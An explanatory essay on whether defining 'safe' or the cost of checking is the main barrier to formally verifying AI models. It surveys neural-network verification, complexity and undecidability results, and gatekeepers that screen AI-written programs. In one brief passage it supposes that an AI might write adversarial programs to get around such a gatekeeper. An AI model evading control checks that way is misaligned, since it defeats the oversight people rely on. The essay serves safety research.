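# Is specification or computational complexity the main obstacle to proving AI safe?

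## What a safety proof requires and how to tell which obstacle comes first

Formal verification is the practice of proving mathematically that a system meets a precise statement of what it should do. In 1949 Alan Turing proved in a short paper, *Checking a Large Routine*, that a small program always stops and returns the factorial of its input. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, notes that proofs about programs still follow Turing's pattern. Engineers now formally verify a fairly narrow range of software, mostly operating-system kernels, compilers, cryptography and access-control code.

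Some researchers want the same assurance for AI systems, including frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time). A proof would cover every input, while a test only shows that a model behaved well on the inputs the testers tried.

A proof that an AI model is safe has to overcome two obstacles. The specification obstacle is stating formally and correctly what "safe" means. The checking obstacle is proving that the model meets that definition, which may take far too much computation or be impossible. Which obstacle stops a project first determines whether it needs a better definition or a faster verifier, and improving one doesn't make up for lacking the other.

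### The parts of a verification problem

*Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues) describes verification as a procedure with three inputs: a representation of the system, a model of its environment, and the property that the two together should have. The verifier returns either a proof or a counterexample, meaning a concrete run in which the property fails. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of proposals that would give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. These proposals build on much the same parts: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

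The problem is simpler if the system is a single neural network and its surroundings do not matter, because the network is then just a function f that turns one list of numbers into another. In *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) write the property to be proved as an implication: if the input x lies in a set X, then the output f(x) lies in a set Y. The most-studied case is local robustness, the property that small changes to one given input do not change the network's answer. If that input is a photograph, for example, X contains every input within some small distance ε of it, and Y contains every output in which the desired label scores highest.

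A verifier may return "holds", "violated" or "unknown". It is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier returns "holds". In Liu and colleagues' definition, it is complete if it never returns "unknown" and returns "violated" only when the property fails. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. Completeness alone can also be easy under the weaker definition that Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) use in *No Soundness in the Real World*, which requires only that the verifier return "holds" whenever the property holds. They point out that a search for bad inputs meets this definition, because it will find none if none exist. Red-teaming a chatbot, in which people try to provoke bad replies, is also complete by this definition, but it can't serve as a proof because it isn't sound.

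### A proof small enough to do by hand

Take a network with one input, one output and two hidden units:

f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x − 2)

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is a common building block of neural networks that returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The specification is that f(x) ≤ 1 for every x from 0 to 3. Testing individual inputs can't prove this, because the range contains infinitely many numbers, but a proof with three cases can.

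- If 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, both units return 0, so f(x) = 0.
- If 1 < x ≤ 2, only ReLU(x − 1) is active, so f(x) = x − 1, which is at most 1.
- If 2 < x ≤ 3, both units are active, so f(x) = (x − 1) − (x − 2) = 1.

So the property holds. Two units that are each on or off allow four combinations, but the list has only three because the fourth would require x to be both above 2 and below 1. Each additional unit can double the number of combinations, which is how the checking obstacle arises.

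A verifier can avoid the cases by running whole intervals through the network instead of single numbers, a technique Albarghouthi covers in a chapter. For x between 0 and 3, ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 2 and ReLU(x − 2) lies between 0 and 1, so their difference lies between −1 and 2. This range is called a sound overapproximation because it includes every value the network can produce, along with some it can't. Since 2 is more than 1, the verifier has to return "unknown" even though the property is true. Cutting the input range into smaller pieces tightens the bound, but not enough to prove the property in this example. On a piece of width w between 2 and 3, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1 + w, which is always more than 1, because it treats the two units as if they varied independently. A verifier that keeps the algebra can cancel the two x's and finish at once, but it has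 to do more bookkeeping.

The property took one line to state and its meaning is unambiguous, but 1 may be the wrong ceiling. If f set the dose of a drug and the safe limit were 0.8, the proof would still hold and the patient could still get too much. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) calls a proof against a subtly wrong specification "inconsequential" because the bug is still there after the proof.

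The system in a proof is also only a model of the deployed one. The three cases concern an ideal f that works on real numbers, whereas computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, so the order of operations can change the result. In double precision with downward rounding, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 comes to 0, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 comes to 1. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour that is triggered by such quirks of the deployment hardware and software, and all the verifiers they tested failed to bound what the deployed networks did. They argue that verifying the deployed network is computationally much harder than verifying the ideal one.

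### Outputs and outcomes

The ceiling on f is a property of a network's output. Safety mostly concerns what happens afterwards. Seshia and colleagues give the example of an automatic emergency braking system, in which a camera feeds images to a network that detects obstacles and a controller brakes the car when something is close. They write the requirement in signal temporal logic, a language for statements about quantities that change over time:

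G [AV moving ⇒ dist(x_AV, x_env) > Δ]

G means "at all times", AV is the autonomous vehicle, x_AV and x_env are the positions of the vehicle and of the objects around it, and Δ is a minimum safe distance. The formula requires the car's distance to every obstacle to exceed Δ whenever the car is moving. The formula is precise, but how it treats some cases is debatable. A parked car satisfies it however close a lorry comes, and a moving car violates it if another driver swerves too near.

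The formula doesn't mention the network's output. That is a large part of its appeal, because Seshia and colleagues consider it "very hard, if not impossible" to specify a perceptual task such as recognising a pedestrian. They avoided that problem by specifying the behaviour of the whole car instead of the network, but a proof now needs a model of the brakes, the road and the other drivers. When they worked back from the formula to the network, they got guidance on where to search for counterexamples, but not a specification for the network itself.

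Dalrymple and colleagues describe the two kinds of property as input-output relations and input-outcome relations, and observe that without a world model a verifier can handle only relations between inputs and outputs. Software engineers had worked out the logic of this long before. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, distinguishes a requirement R, which is a condition the customer wants to be true of the world, from a specification S, which is a condition on the machine's behaviour at its interface with the world. A set of environment assertions E, true whatever the machine does, connects them:

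E, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from E and S together. (Writers on AI safety tend to use "specification" for R and S alike.)

Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, illustrate this with a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The requirement is that entries never exceed payments. The controlling computer can't detect entries, but it can detect coins and pushes on the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier. It can still enforce the requirement because of two facts about the turnstile: every entry needs its own push beforehand, and nobody can push a locked barrier. So if the computer locks the barrier in time to keep pushes from exceeding coins, entries can't exceed coins either. The proof depends on both facts being true. A visitor who climbs over the barrier breaks the requirement even though the computer still meets its specification.

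Jackson also explains why S is so much easier to write than R. Engineers designed the keyboard so that there is no doubt whether someone hit a particular key, but there can be real doubt whether one car "hit" another in a traffic incident. For a chatbot, "the reply contains this string" is like the statement about the key. "The reply harmed the person who read it" is like the one about the cars, but even harder to settle, since the harm may come weeks later and through other people's decisions.

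### Two thought experiments

An obstacle is binding if removing only that obstacle would let people prove more. One way to test this is to imagine removing each obstacle in turn and ask what people could then prove about a chatbot.

Suppose first that we had an instant checker that correctly answered any formal question. A developer could prove that no prompt up to a given length makes the chatbot reproduce a particular secret key from its training data, that replacing a word with a listed synonym never flips a yes-or-no answer, or that no reply scores above 0.9 on a given harm classifier, a second network trained to recognise harmful text. These would be remarkable results, but none would establish that the chatbot is harmless. The classifier theorem comes closest, but it only bounds a score, so the chatbot could still produce harmful text that the classifier scores low. The checker couldn't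 identify such text because nobody has yet formally defined "harmful" without relying on the classifier's score.

This experiment is less far-fetched than it would have been a few years ago. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), the frontier models of late 2025 crossed a threshold in formal proof. Nobody has to trust a language model's proof, because the kernel of a proof assistant (the small core program that checks each step) rejects it if it is wrong. The paper concludes that reviewing and testing specifications now matters more than ever. But a machine that finds proofs quickly still falls short of a checker with no computational limits, because skill at finding proofs won't help if the shortest proof that a large network has some property is astronomically long.

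Now suppose instead that we had a perfect formal definition of harmlessness, but checking still took as much computation as it does today. If a computer could evaluate the definition on one reply with a reasonable amount of computation, engineers could put a gatekeeper behind the chatbot that lets a reply through only if it passes the check. They could then prove, without analyzing the network's internals, that the combined system never emits a harmful reply. A proof that the chatbot itself never produces a harmful reply would have to cover every possible prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10^470 prompts that are 100 tokens long.

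It matters whether the gift includes a world model. Dalrymple and colleagues use this case, a chatbot that should never give harmful advice, and note that whether advice is harmful may depend on many facts about the world. If harm is defined by outcomes, the gatekeeper can't apply the definition without a world model. Someone who counts the world model as part of the specification will therefore see a much bigger specification obstacle than someone who counts it separately, and the two may mistake this difference in definitions for a disagreement about the facts.

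The experiments also give different results for different properties. Local robustness has had a formal definition for years, so a new definition would add nothing, but a checker without computational limits would help a great deal. Checking is therefore the binding obstacle for that property. For some properties, a proof might require both a new definition and such a checker. Neither obstacle would then be binding in the strict sense, because removing only one would not make a proof possible.

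### What "hard to specify" can mean

People mean different things when they call specification the bottleneck. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of agents built on language models, concludes that the specification bottleneck is "real and underaddressed". Its evidence is that methods for translating plain language into formal statements usually get the syntax right but get the meaning right much less often, so a proof built on the result may give false assurance. On this reading, a correct formal statement exists, and the obstacle is the skilled labour and careful review needed to find it. Better translation methods would reduce the problem.

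Albarghouthi makes a stronger claim: tasks such as recognising cats or translating English into Hindi cannot be defined mathematically at all, and that is the whole reason for using deep learning on them. He adds that people can often still define some desirable properties of a network that does such a task, including robustness. If harmlessness is like these tasks, no amount of work will produce a mathematical definition of it.

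Disagreement about what counts as harm is a separate problem. Dalrymple and colleagues call "harm" a vague predicate, with edge cases where people disagree about whether someone has been harmed. Jackson found that even ordinary words such as "sale" and "payment" mean different things to different speakers, and to the same speaker at different times. If a chatbot explains to a healthy adult how to fast for five days, one formal rule could forbid the reply and another could allow it. Both rules might be easy to write, but logic doesn't determine which to adopt. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally leave the criteria for acceptable risk to collective deliberation.

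How much a perfect definition of harmlessness would help depends on why specification is hard. If the difficulty is the amount of work involved, having the definition would save years. If harmlessness cannot be stated, no one can supply such a definition. If people disagree about what harmlessness means, there are several candidate definitions, and a proof relative to one of them will reassure only those who accept it.

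In *High Impact Careers in Formal Verification*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Quinn Dougherty distinguished three cases for how fully people will eventually be able to specify safe AI. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, summarized them in the Alignment Newsletter. Safety is formally specifiable if people can write a specification for safe AI and also find a computational description or implementation of it. It is informally specifiable if they can write the specification mathematically or philosophically but can't produce a computational version. It is nonspecifiable if nobody will ever write it down. Formal verification applies only to the first case, and Shah adds that no one seems to expect safety to be formally specifiable in practice.

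The two obstacles are hard to separate for informally specifiable safety. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that one might define harm by how a group of wise humans would hypothetically judge an outcome. Anyone can write that definition down, and a logician could make it precise with some work, but no computer can evaluate it. Such a definition avoids the specification obstacle only by moving the whole difficulty to checking. The perfect definition in the thought experiment must therefore be one that a machine can apply.

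### The thesis as premises

The disputed thesis is that specification, more than computational cost, is what keeps people from proving frontier models safe. It needs four premises.

1. Nobody has a formal statement of harmlessness, covering open-ended text and its effects in the world, that matches what people mean by the word.
2. More effort with known methods, including specifications that AI systems write, will not soon produce one.
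3. The properties that people can already state fall well short of safety, even taken together.
4. Given a correct statement that a machine can evaluate, a proof would be within reach, either because verifiers can cope with a frontier model or because engineers can arrange the system so that a cheaper check is enough.

If premises 1 to 3 are true, a checker with no computational limits would still leave the main question open. Premise 4 is needed to show that a definition of harmlessness would settle it. If premise 4 is false, safety proofs need both the checker and the definition, and the thesis is wrong as stated, however hard harmlessness is to define.

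Premise 3 may be the easiest to challenge. Suppose a developer could prove that an AI system never spends money, never copies its own weights and never touches a production server without permission. Some people would say that this proof covers most of the danger, so it would hardly matter whether anyone ever defines harmlessness.

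## The cost of checking a property once it has been stated

A property holds if it has no counterexample, so theorists study verification as the problem of deciding whether any allowed input produces an output that breaks the property. Sälzer and Lange (2022) define this problem for a single network in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. An instance consists of the network, linear inequalities that describe the allowed inputs, and linear inequalities that describe the outputs to look for, which in verification are the bad ones. Suppose the two-unit network f from the previous section sets the dose of a drug, and a dose of 0.9 or more is too much. The instance is f with the inequalities 0 ≤ x ≤ 3 and f(x) ≥ 0.9. The answer is yes, because f(2) = 1. A "no" would have proved that the dose stays below 0.9 for every allowed input.

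### One ReLU network is already hard

Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A problem is in NP if every yes-instance has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the instance's size. It is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can also be translated into it in polynomial time. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most theorists believe none exists.

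Katz and colleagues used the bad input itself as evidence of a violation, since anyone can run the network on it and check the output. Sälzer and Lange found a gap in this argument because inputs are real numbers, and nothing in the argument limits how many digits a bad input might need. They repaired the proof by guessing which units are active instead of guessing the bad input. Once every unit is fixed as on or off, the network becomes an ordinary linear function, and the condition that a unit is on is itself a linear inequality. This leaves a system of linear equations and inequalities, called a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time.

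If we guess that ReLU(x − 1) is on and ReLU(x − 2) is off, then 1 ≤ x ≤ 2 and f(x) = x − 1. Adding the condition x − 1 ≥ 0.9 gives a system with the solution x = 1.95, so the guess was right. A network with k units has 2^k such on/off patterns, and the answer is "yes" if at least one of them gives a system with a solution, and "no" otherwise. If k stays below a fixed constant, a computer can solve the whole problem in polynomial time by trying every pattern.

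A safety proof must show that the answer to "Does any input violate the property?" is "no". Unless every problem with short evidence for "yes" also has short evidence for "no" (NP = coNP, which most theorists doubt), any proof system will leave some networks that have the property without a proof of polynomial length.

To show that the problem is as hard as anything in NP, Katz and colleagues translated 3-SAT into it. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all the clauses at once. Let the network's inputs a, b and c stand for the variables, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For this clause, define

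s = a + b + (1 − c)

which counts how many of the three parts are true. The clause gadget then computes

1 − ReLU(1 − s)

If no part is true, s = 0 and the gadget outputs 0. If one part is true, s = 1 and it outputs 1. If two or three are true, 1 − s is negative, so the ReLU returns 0 and the output is still 1. The gadget uses a ReLU to cap the output this way. The network adds up the outputs of all m clauses, and a total of m counts as the "violation". Without the cap, a clause with three true parts would contribute 3 and could offset two false clauses elsewhere.

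The construction is still incomplete because the inputs can be any real numbers. If every input is 1/2, then every part of every clause equals 1/2, every s is 1.5, and every clause outputs 1, so even a contradictory formula would appear to have a solution. The network therefore needs another gadget that keeps each input near 0 or 1. Linear inequalities alone can't do that, because if they allow 0 and 1, they also allow everything in between.

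Katz and colleagues used ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for a small ε and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. This doesn't work as printed: at x = 1/2 both units are off and the result is 0, which passes. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with

ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2

and required the result to be 0. The expression equals |x − 1/2| − 1/2, which is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. With that correction the theorem stands.

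So a verifier that was fast on all ReLU networks would also solve 3-SAT quickly, and through it every problem in NP. Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem remains NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, and also for networks whose weights and biases take only three values (one negative, one positive and zero). *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) extends the construction to turn logical formulas into 96 benchmark problems for verifiers.

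### Transformers and texts of any length

The networks discussed so far take a fixed number of inputs. Language models are transformers, which take a text of varying length as a sequence of tokens. Their characteristic component is attention, which computes a score, for each position in the text, for the other positions and passes along information from them, favoring those that score highest. The commonly used kind, softmax attention, takes a weighted average over all positions. Theorists often study hard attention, which uses only the top-scoring positions.

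The basic problem for transformers is emptiness, which asks whether the model accepts any text at all. Other properties reduce to it. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) gives the example of a model that should accept an input only if every key is followed by a permitted value. The property fails exactly when the model accepts some text in which a key is not followed by a permitted value.

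Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, proved that emptiness is EXPSPACE-complete for transformers with unique hard attention. EXPSPACE is the class of problems solvable with memory exponential in the size of the instance. In unique hard attention, each position draws on a single other position, taking the leftmost or rightmost if there is a tie. These transformers get information about word order only from masking, which restricts attention to earlier (or later) positions. The hardness holds even if every number in the model is an integer of fixed size.

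The proof uses texts of the form 0000a#0001b#0010a#…, in which each block contains a binary number. At each # sign, a small transformer can attend to the previous # sign and check that the number has increased by one. It can therefore reject any text that doesn't run through all 2^N values of an N-bit counter. Bergsträßer and colleagues then arrange such blocks into a grid with 2^N columns and any number of rows. At each block, the transformer can attend to the most recent earlier block with the same number, which is in the same column one row back, so it can also check each row against the previous one.

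Each row of such a grid can record one step of a computation on a computer with exponentially large memory. Whether the transformer accepts any text then depends on whether that computation finishes. The shortest accepted text can be 2^(2^n) tokens long, even though the transformer's size is only polynomial in n. For n = 10, that is more than 10^308 tokens.

Sälzer and colleagues earlier found a somewhat smaller bound for a different design. Their models are encoders, which map a text to a verdict instead of generating a reply. With fixed-width numbers and arbitrary position encodings, emptiness is decidable but NEXP-hard. NEXP resembles NP except that the evidence may be exponentially long. The problem is decidable because fixed-width numbers limit how many positions attention can distinguish. If an encoder accepts a very long text, one can cut pieces out of it without changing the verdict,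 so it is enough to search texts of at most exponential length. This doesn't conflict with the doubly exponential texts above, since these encoders have no masking. The hardness proof needs hard attention, and Sälzer and colleagues say it's unclear whether the proof carries over to softmax.

Both results are firmer than the one for ReLU networks in that problems hard for NEXP or EXPSPACE provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, while this is only conjectured for NP-complete problems.

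Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025), in *The Counting Power of Transformers*, went further and proved that emptiness is undecidable for softmax transformers with only two attention layers, no position encodings and no masking. Undecidable means that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, however long it runs. Without information about word order, such a model can only count words, but it can test polynomial inequalities in the counts. One could build a transformer that accepts a text exactly if the words "red", "green" and "blue" all occur in it and

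#(red)³ + #(green)³ = #(blue)³

This transformer accepts no text, but proving that requires a case of Fermat's last theorem. Yuri Matiyasevich showed, in his solution to Hilbert's tenth problem, that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, so no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary transformer of this kind accepts any text. The result requires arithmetic whose precision grows with the length of the text, although logarithmic growth is enough. The theorem doesn't apply to a deployed model, because it uses a fixed number of bits per number.

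The exact assumptions matter a good deal here, and small changes move the answer from "undecidable" to "decidable but hopeless in the worst case":

| Attention | Information about word order | Precision of numbers | Length of text | Difficulty of emptiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique hard | Masking only | Fixed | Unlimited | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Hard, in an encoder | Arbitrary position encodings | Fixed | Unlimited | Decidable, NEXP-hard |
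| Softmax or hard, in an encoder | Repeating position encodings | Fixed | Unlimited | In NEXP |
| Hard, in an encoder | Position encodings that can express a running sum | Grows with the logarithm of the length | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Softmax, two layers | None | Grows with the length | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Any computable kind | Any computable kind | Any | At most n tokens | Decidable, in NP or NEXP |

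The complexity class in the last row depends on how the token limit counts toward the size of the instance. If a limit of n tokens adds n to the size, the problem is in NP. If only the number of digits in the limit counts, so that a limit of 1,000,000 tokens adds 7, the problem is in NEXP. For families of encoders that include the undecidable ones in the fourth row, the problem is NP-complete under the first method and NEXP-complete under the second, so limiting the length makes it decidable but still hard.

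### Rice's theorem and agents with tools

A single pass through a fixed-precision transformer is a bounded computation, but the computation may not be bounded if the model can write any number of intermediate steps or use an external memory. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) proves that an idealised softmax transformer, in which attention scores scale with the logarithm of the text's length, can carry out any computation that a general-purpose computer can. Rice's theorem, a very broad impossibility result from 1953, applies to systems with this ability.

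Rice's theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how its code looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. The proof is short. Say the property is safety, and a program that runs forever without doing anything counts as safe. Take any program M and write a new one that first runs M to the end and then does something unsafe. If M never stops, the new program is safe, and if M stops, it is unsafe. An algorithm that decided safety would therefore decide whether M stops. That is the halting problem, which Turing proved undecidable in 1936. (If running forever counts as unsafe, the same trick works with a program that does something safe at the end.)

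In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) notes that Rice's theorem doesn't cover structural properties, such as whether a machine has at most 100 states. But safety is about what a system does, so the theorem applies to it.

Several recent papers apply this mathematics to AI agents. *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) defines an agent as a loop in which a language model requests a program, a computer runs it, and the output goes back into the model's context. The proof uses an agent that requests a harmless program p and, if p halts, requests a dangerous program q. This agent is unsafe exactly if p halts. The halting problem arises here from the tool that runs the programs, even though the language model's behavior is fully understood.

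The undecidability result comes from Turing, as the construction shows. Franco and Gershenson add to it by locating the problem in the agent loop and analyzing what happens when context, values and running time are all limited. Safety then becomes decidable but PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. They also show that agents that are safe individually can be unsafe together.

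Pérez-Acle (2026) is unusually clear about which parts of *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* are not new. The paper considers a gatekeeper that inspects programs written by an AI and must decide whether each may run. Its three example rules are that a program must never perform a forbidden action, never let its published output depend on a secret, and always answer eventually.

Running the program will eventually expose any violation involving the forbidden action, but no checkable form of evidence can establish the safety of every safe program. With secrecy, even violations can't always be confirmed. If one run has published a line that the other hasn't, the other may have stopped or may just be slow. A promise to answer eventually has the same problem, because at any point an endless wait looks the same as a long one.

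Pérez-Acle presents that asymmetry between the rules as new, along with a result about time limits. If a rule concerns only the first T steps of a program, a gatekeeper can always check it by running the program for T steps. But any gatekeeper that is always correct must take roughly that long on some programs.

Much of the remaining work restates known theorems in the vocabulary of AI safety. Gumbau Mezquita combines Rice's theorem with Gödel's incompleteness theorem and with Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which rules out any procedure that lists all the statements true in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita also shows that no algorithm can determine whether a certified system will still be safe after it rewrites itself, and acknowledges that this is Rice's theorem applied to the property of staying safe.

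I would be more careful still with

 the conclusion that Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, draws. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan considers statements of the form "x complies with the policy, and K(x) > n" and proves that for large enough n, no fixed sound proof system can prove any of them.

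The argument is Gregory Chaitin's, from the 1970s. If the system could prove such a statement, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one and then print x, so K(x) would be small after all. The proof works even without the policy, because the unprovable part of the statement is K(x) > n. Hasan's conclusion that a fixed verifier must miss some compliant cases therefore doesn't follow. If the policy is "the car stays at least two metres from every listed obstacle", a verifier can compute whether x complies, however complex x is.

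Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, describes two further results. Agarwal (2026) shows that deciding a non-trivial alignment property over all inputs is NP-hard for feed-forward networks and undecidable for Turing-complete systems. Yao (2025) identifies settings in which checking a strict safety requirement is coNP-complete. As Großmann describes them, Agarwal's two bounds match those of Katz and Rice, and membership in coNP is expected for a problem whose "no" answers have short evidence.

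### What worst-case results leave open

All these theorems concern methods that must work on every network, transformer or program of some kind. They don't establish that any particular model is hard to verify. Turing, for example, proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts, and in 1949 he proved that his own factorial routine always does. For one model and one property, the answer is either yes or no, so a one-line program that prints the correct answer technically decides the problem. The practical difficulty depends on how long the shortest proof is and whether anyone can find it, which the theorems don't establish.

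The hard cases in the proofs are also peculiar: networks that encode logic puzzles, transformers that contain enormous counters, and agents whose safety depends on whether some other program stops. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for classes of transformers that can't encode such counters and may be easier to verify. They say the evidence is mixed on whether transformers can learn such compact constructions.

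A property can be undecidable in general and still be checkable for particular programs. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in C-RASP, a small programming language, based on counting symbols, that captures much of what transformers can learn. No algorithm can decide for every C-RASP program whether it accepts at least one input (the emptiness problem). But Jiang and colleagues translated the programs into a language with mature verification tools, and for each of their benchmarks, finding a program and verifying it took at most 300 seconds in total. The benchmarks are tiny (one is to recognise balanced brackets), so they show that undecidability needn't prevent verification in practice, but not that verifying a frontier model is within reach.

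Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and on programs designed to defeat the gatekeeper, and concluded that the obstruction arises with adversarial programs, not typical ones. This is modest evidence, because random programs don't much resemble the code that agents write. An AI that wanted to get around a gatekeeper might also write adversarial programs.

But a gatekeeper doesn't have to classify every program. It can refuse whatever it fails to prove safe. If it is sound, an adversarial program can only get itself refused, but undecidability means that the gatekeeper also refuses some harmless programs. Pérez-Acle formalizes this as the need for a checkable list that includes everything the gatekeeper must allow and nothing it must refuse. Whether such a list exists depends on how much the gatekeeper must allow.

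People who verify networks can avoid the hardness theorems in the same way, because the theorems apply only to methods that are both sound and complete. A method that sometimes returns "unknown" is exempt. For instance, *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) uses sound bounds on softmax to certify small attention models that classify images. How much such methods can certify has to be measured.

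The usual reply to arguments from Rice's theorem is that real systems are finite. A deployed model has a limited context and numbers of fixed size, and an operator can stop any tool after ten minutes. The halting problem then disappears, because a checker can in principle try every case. In practice there are too many cases to try. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 prompts of length 1,000. A computer that tested 10^30 prompts a second for 10^20 seconds, longer than the age of the universe, would cover 10^50 of them.

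The figure of 10^5000 describes how much work the most naive method takes, and a proof may need far less. The three-case proof for f covered infinitely many inputs, and if a model's final layer could never output a certain token, we could prove that the model never outputs it without searching over prompts. The figure does show that verification isn't feasible just because the number of inputs is finite. A frontier model may have a short proof of some useful property, or it may have none that would fit on all the world's disks, and worst-case theory doesn't settle which is true.

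### The theorems start from a stated property

All of these results assume a precisely defined property. For ReLU networks the property is a list of linear inequalities, for transformers it is acceptance of a text, and for programs it is a set of permitted behaviours. Franco and Gershenson explicitly assume a class of dangerous programs, because they regard danger as "more of an ethical and philosophical problem than a computational one".

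In the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) distinguishes, much as Albarghouthi does, between properties that have formal definitions, such as robustness and fairness, and those that are extremely hard to write down, such as whether a picture shows a dog. A complexity theorem about robustness therefore doesn't show whether somebody could define "dog", let alone "harmless".

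Rice's theorem applies to any definition of harmlessness that sorts programs by their behaviour into two non-empty groups. It rules out a universal checker for such a definition, but leaves open whether engineers could build a particular system along with a proof that it meets the definition. The theorem applies equally to the property "never prints the word banana", which is easy to specify and just as undecidable for programs in general, so it can't explain why harmlessness should be harder to prove than that property. It also doesn't support premise 4 of the thesis, that a proof would be within reach once someone supplied a correct definition.

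## What can be proved today about trained networks

The main public test of how large a trained network people can verify in practice is the *International Verification of Neural Networks Competition* (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020, with a seventh edition due in Lisbon in July 2026. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best tools are converging on one method. They compute bounds on what each layer can output. If the bounds are too loose to show whether the network has the required property, they split the problem into cases and bound each separately.

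### Bounds and case splits

The two-unit network f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x − 2) illustrates the method. Its output never exceeds 1 for x from 0 to 3, but interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2.

The error grows with depth. Suppose we chain copies of f, multiplying each copy's output by 3 before feeding it into the next. Each copy's actual output is between 0 and 1, so the next one receives inputs from 0 to 3, just like the first. Interval arithmetic puts the first output between −1 and 2, so it puts the second copy's input between −3 and 6, and its output between −4 and 5. After ten copies, the upper bound on the output is 29,525.

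Straight lines give tighter bounds than fixed numbers. If a unit's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then ReLU(z) is never above the line

u(z − l)/(u − l)

and never below the line αz, for any slope α from 0 to 1. In the first copy of f, this means that ReLU(x − 1) is at most 2x/3 and ReLU(x − 2) is at least α(x − 2), so

f(x) ≤ 2x/3 − α(x − 2)

With α = 0 the right-hand side can reach 2, which is no improvement. With α = 2/3 the x's cancel and the bound is 4/3 everywhere. The winner of VNN-COMP 2025, a tool called α,β-CROWN, searches for good slopes automatically. Lines slow the growth of the error but don't stop it:

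| Copies of f | True maximum | Upper bound from intervals | Upper bound from lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 1 | 14 | 2.48 |
| 4 | 1 | 41 | 3.49 |

(The last column bounds one copy at a time. Real tools trace the lines back through several layers, which helps further.)

A bound of 4/3 doesn't prove that f(x) ≤ 1, so the verifier picks a unit that could be either on or off and considers the two cases separately. Suppose it picks ReLU(x − 2).

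- If the unit is off, x is at most 2, so f(x) = ReLU(x − 1), which is at most 1.
- If the unit is on, x is at least 2. The other unit must then be on too, so f(x) = (x − 1) − (x − 2) = 1.

That completes the proof, with one fewer case than the proof by hand. If either case had remained unproved, the verifier would have split it again on another unit. The verifier keeps splitting cases until it has proved them all, found a real counterexample or run out of time. Computer scientists call this procedure branch and bound.

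Choosing the right unit to split on can greatly reduce the work. Four copies of f have eight units and 256 on/off patterns, of which only nine can occur. Splitting on ReLU(x − 2) in the last copy proves the property immediately, because the two-case argument doesn't depend on where x came from. Splitting on the same unit in the first copy leaves a case where the bounds for the other three copies are still far too loose to prove it. In a real network nobody knows the best unit in advance, and each split that doesn't help can double the remaining work.

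### Results from VNN-COMP 2025

Seven tools completed the 2025 competition. Each problem consisted of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool had to prove the property or produce a counterexample. The organisers allowed at most six hours per benchmark (a set of related problems), so the limits for individual problems were short, ranging from 20 seconds for small sentence classifiers to 480 seconds for networks that recognise traffic signs. Each tool ran on one rented machine with at most one graphics processor.

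In the regular track, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of 2,699 problems, or 95%. It proved 1,493 properties and found counterexamples to 1,082. The overall figure depends a good deal on one benchmark, safeNLP, which contributed 1,080 problems about two tiny networks. Results on some of the other benchmarks, including two from a separate extended track (ViT and VGG-16), were more mixed:

| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
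|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | Advising aircraft how to avoid collisions | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| ViT | Classifying images with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
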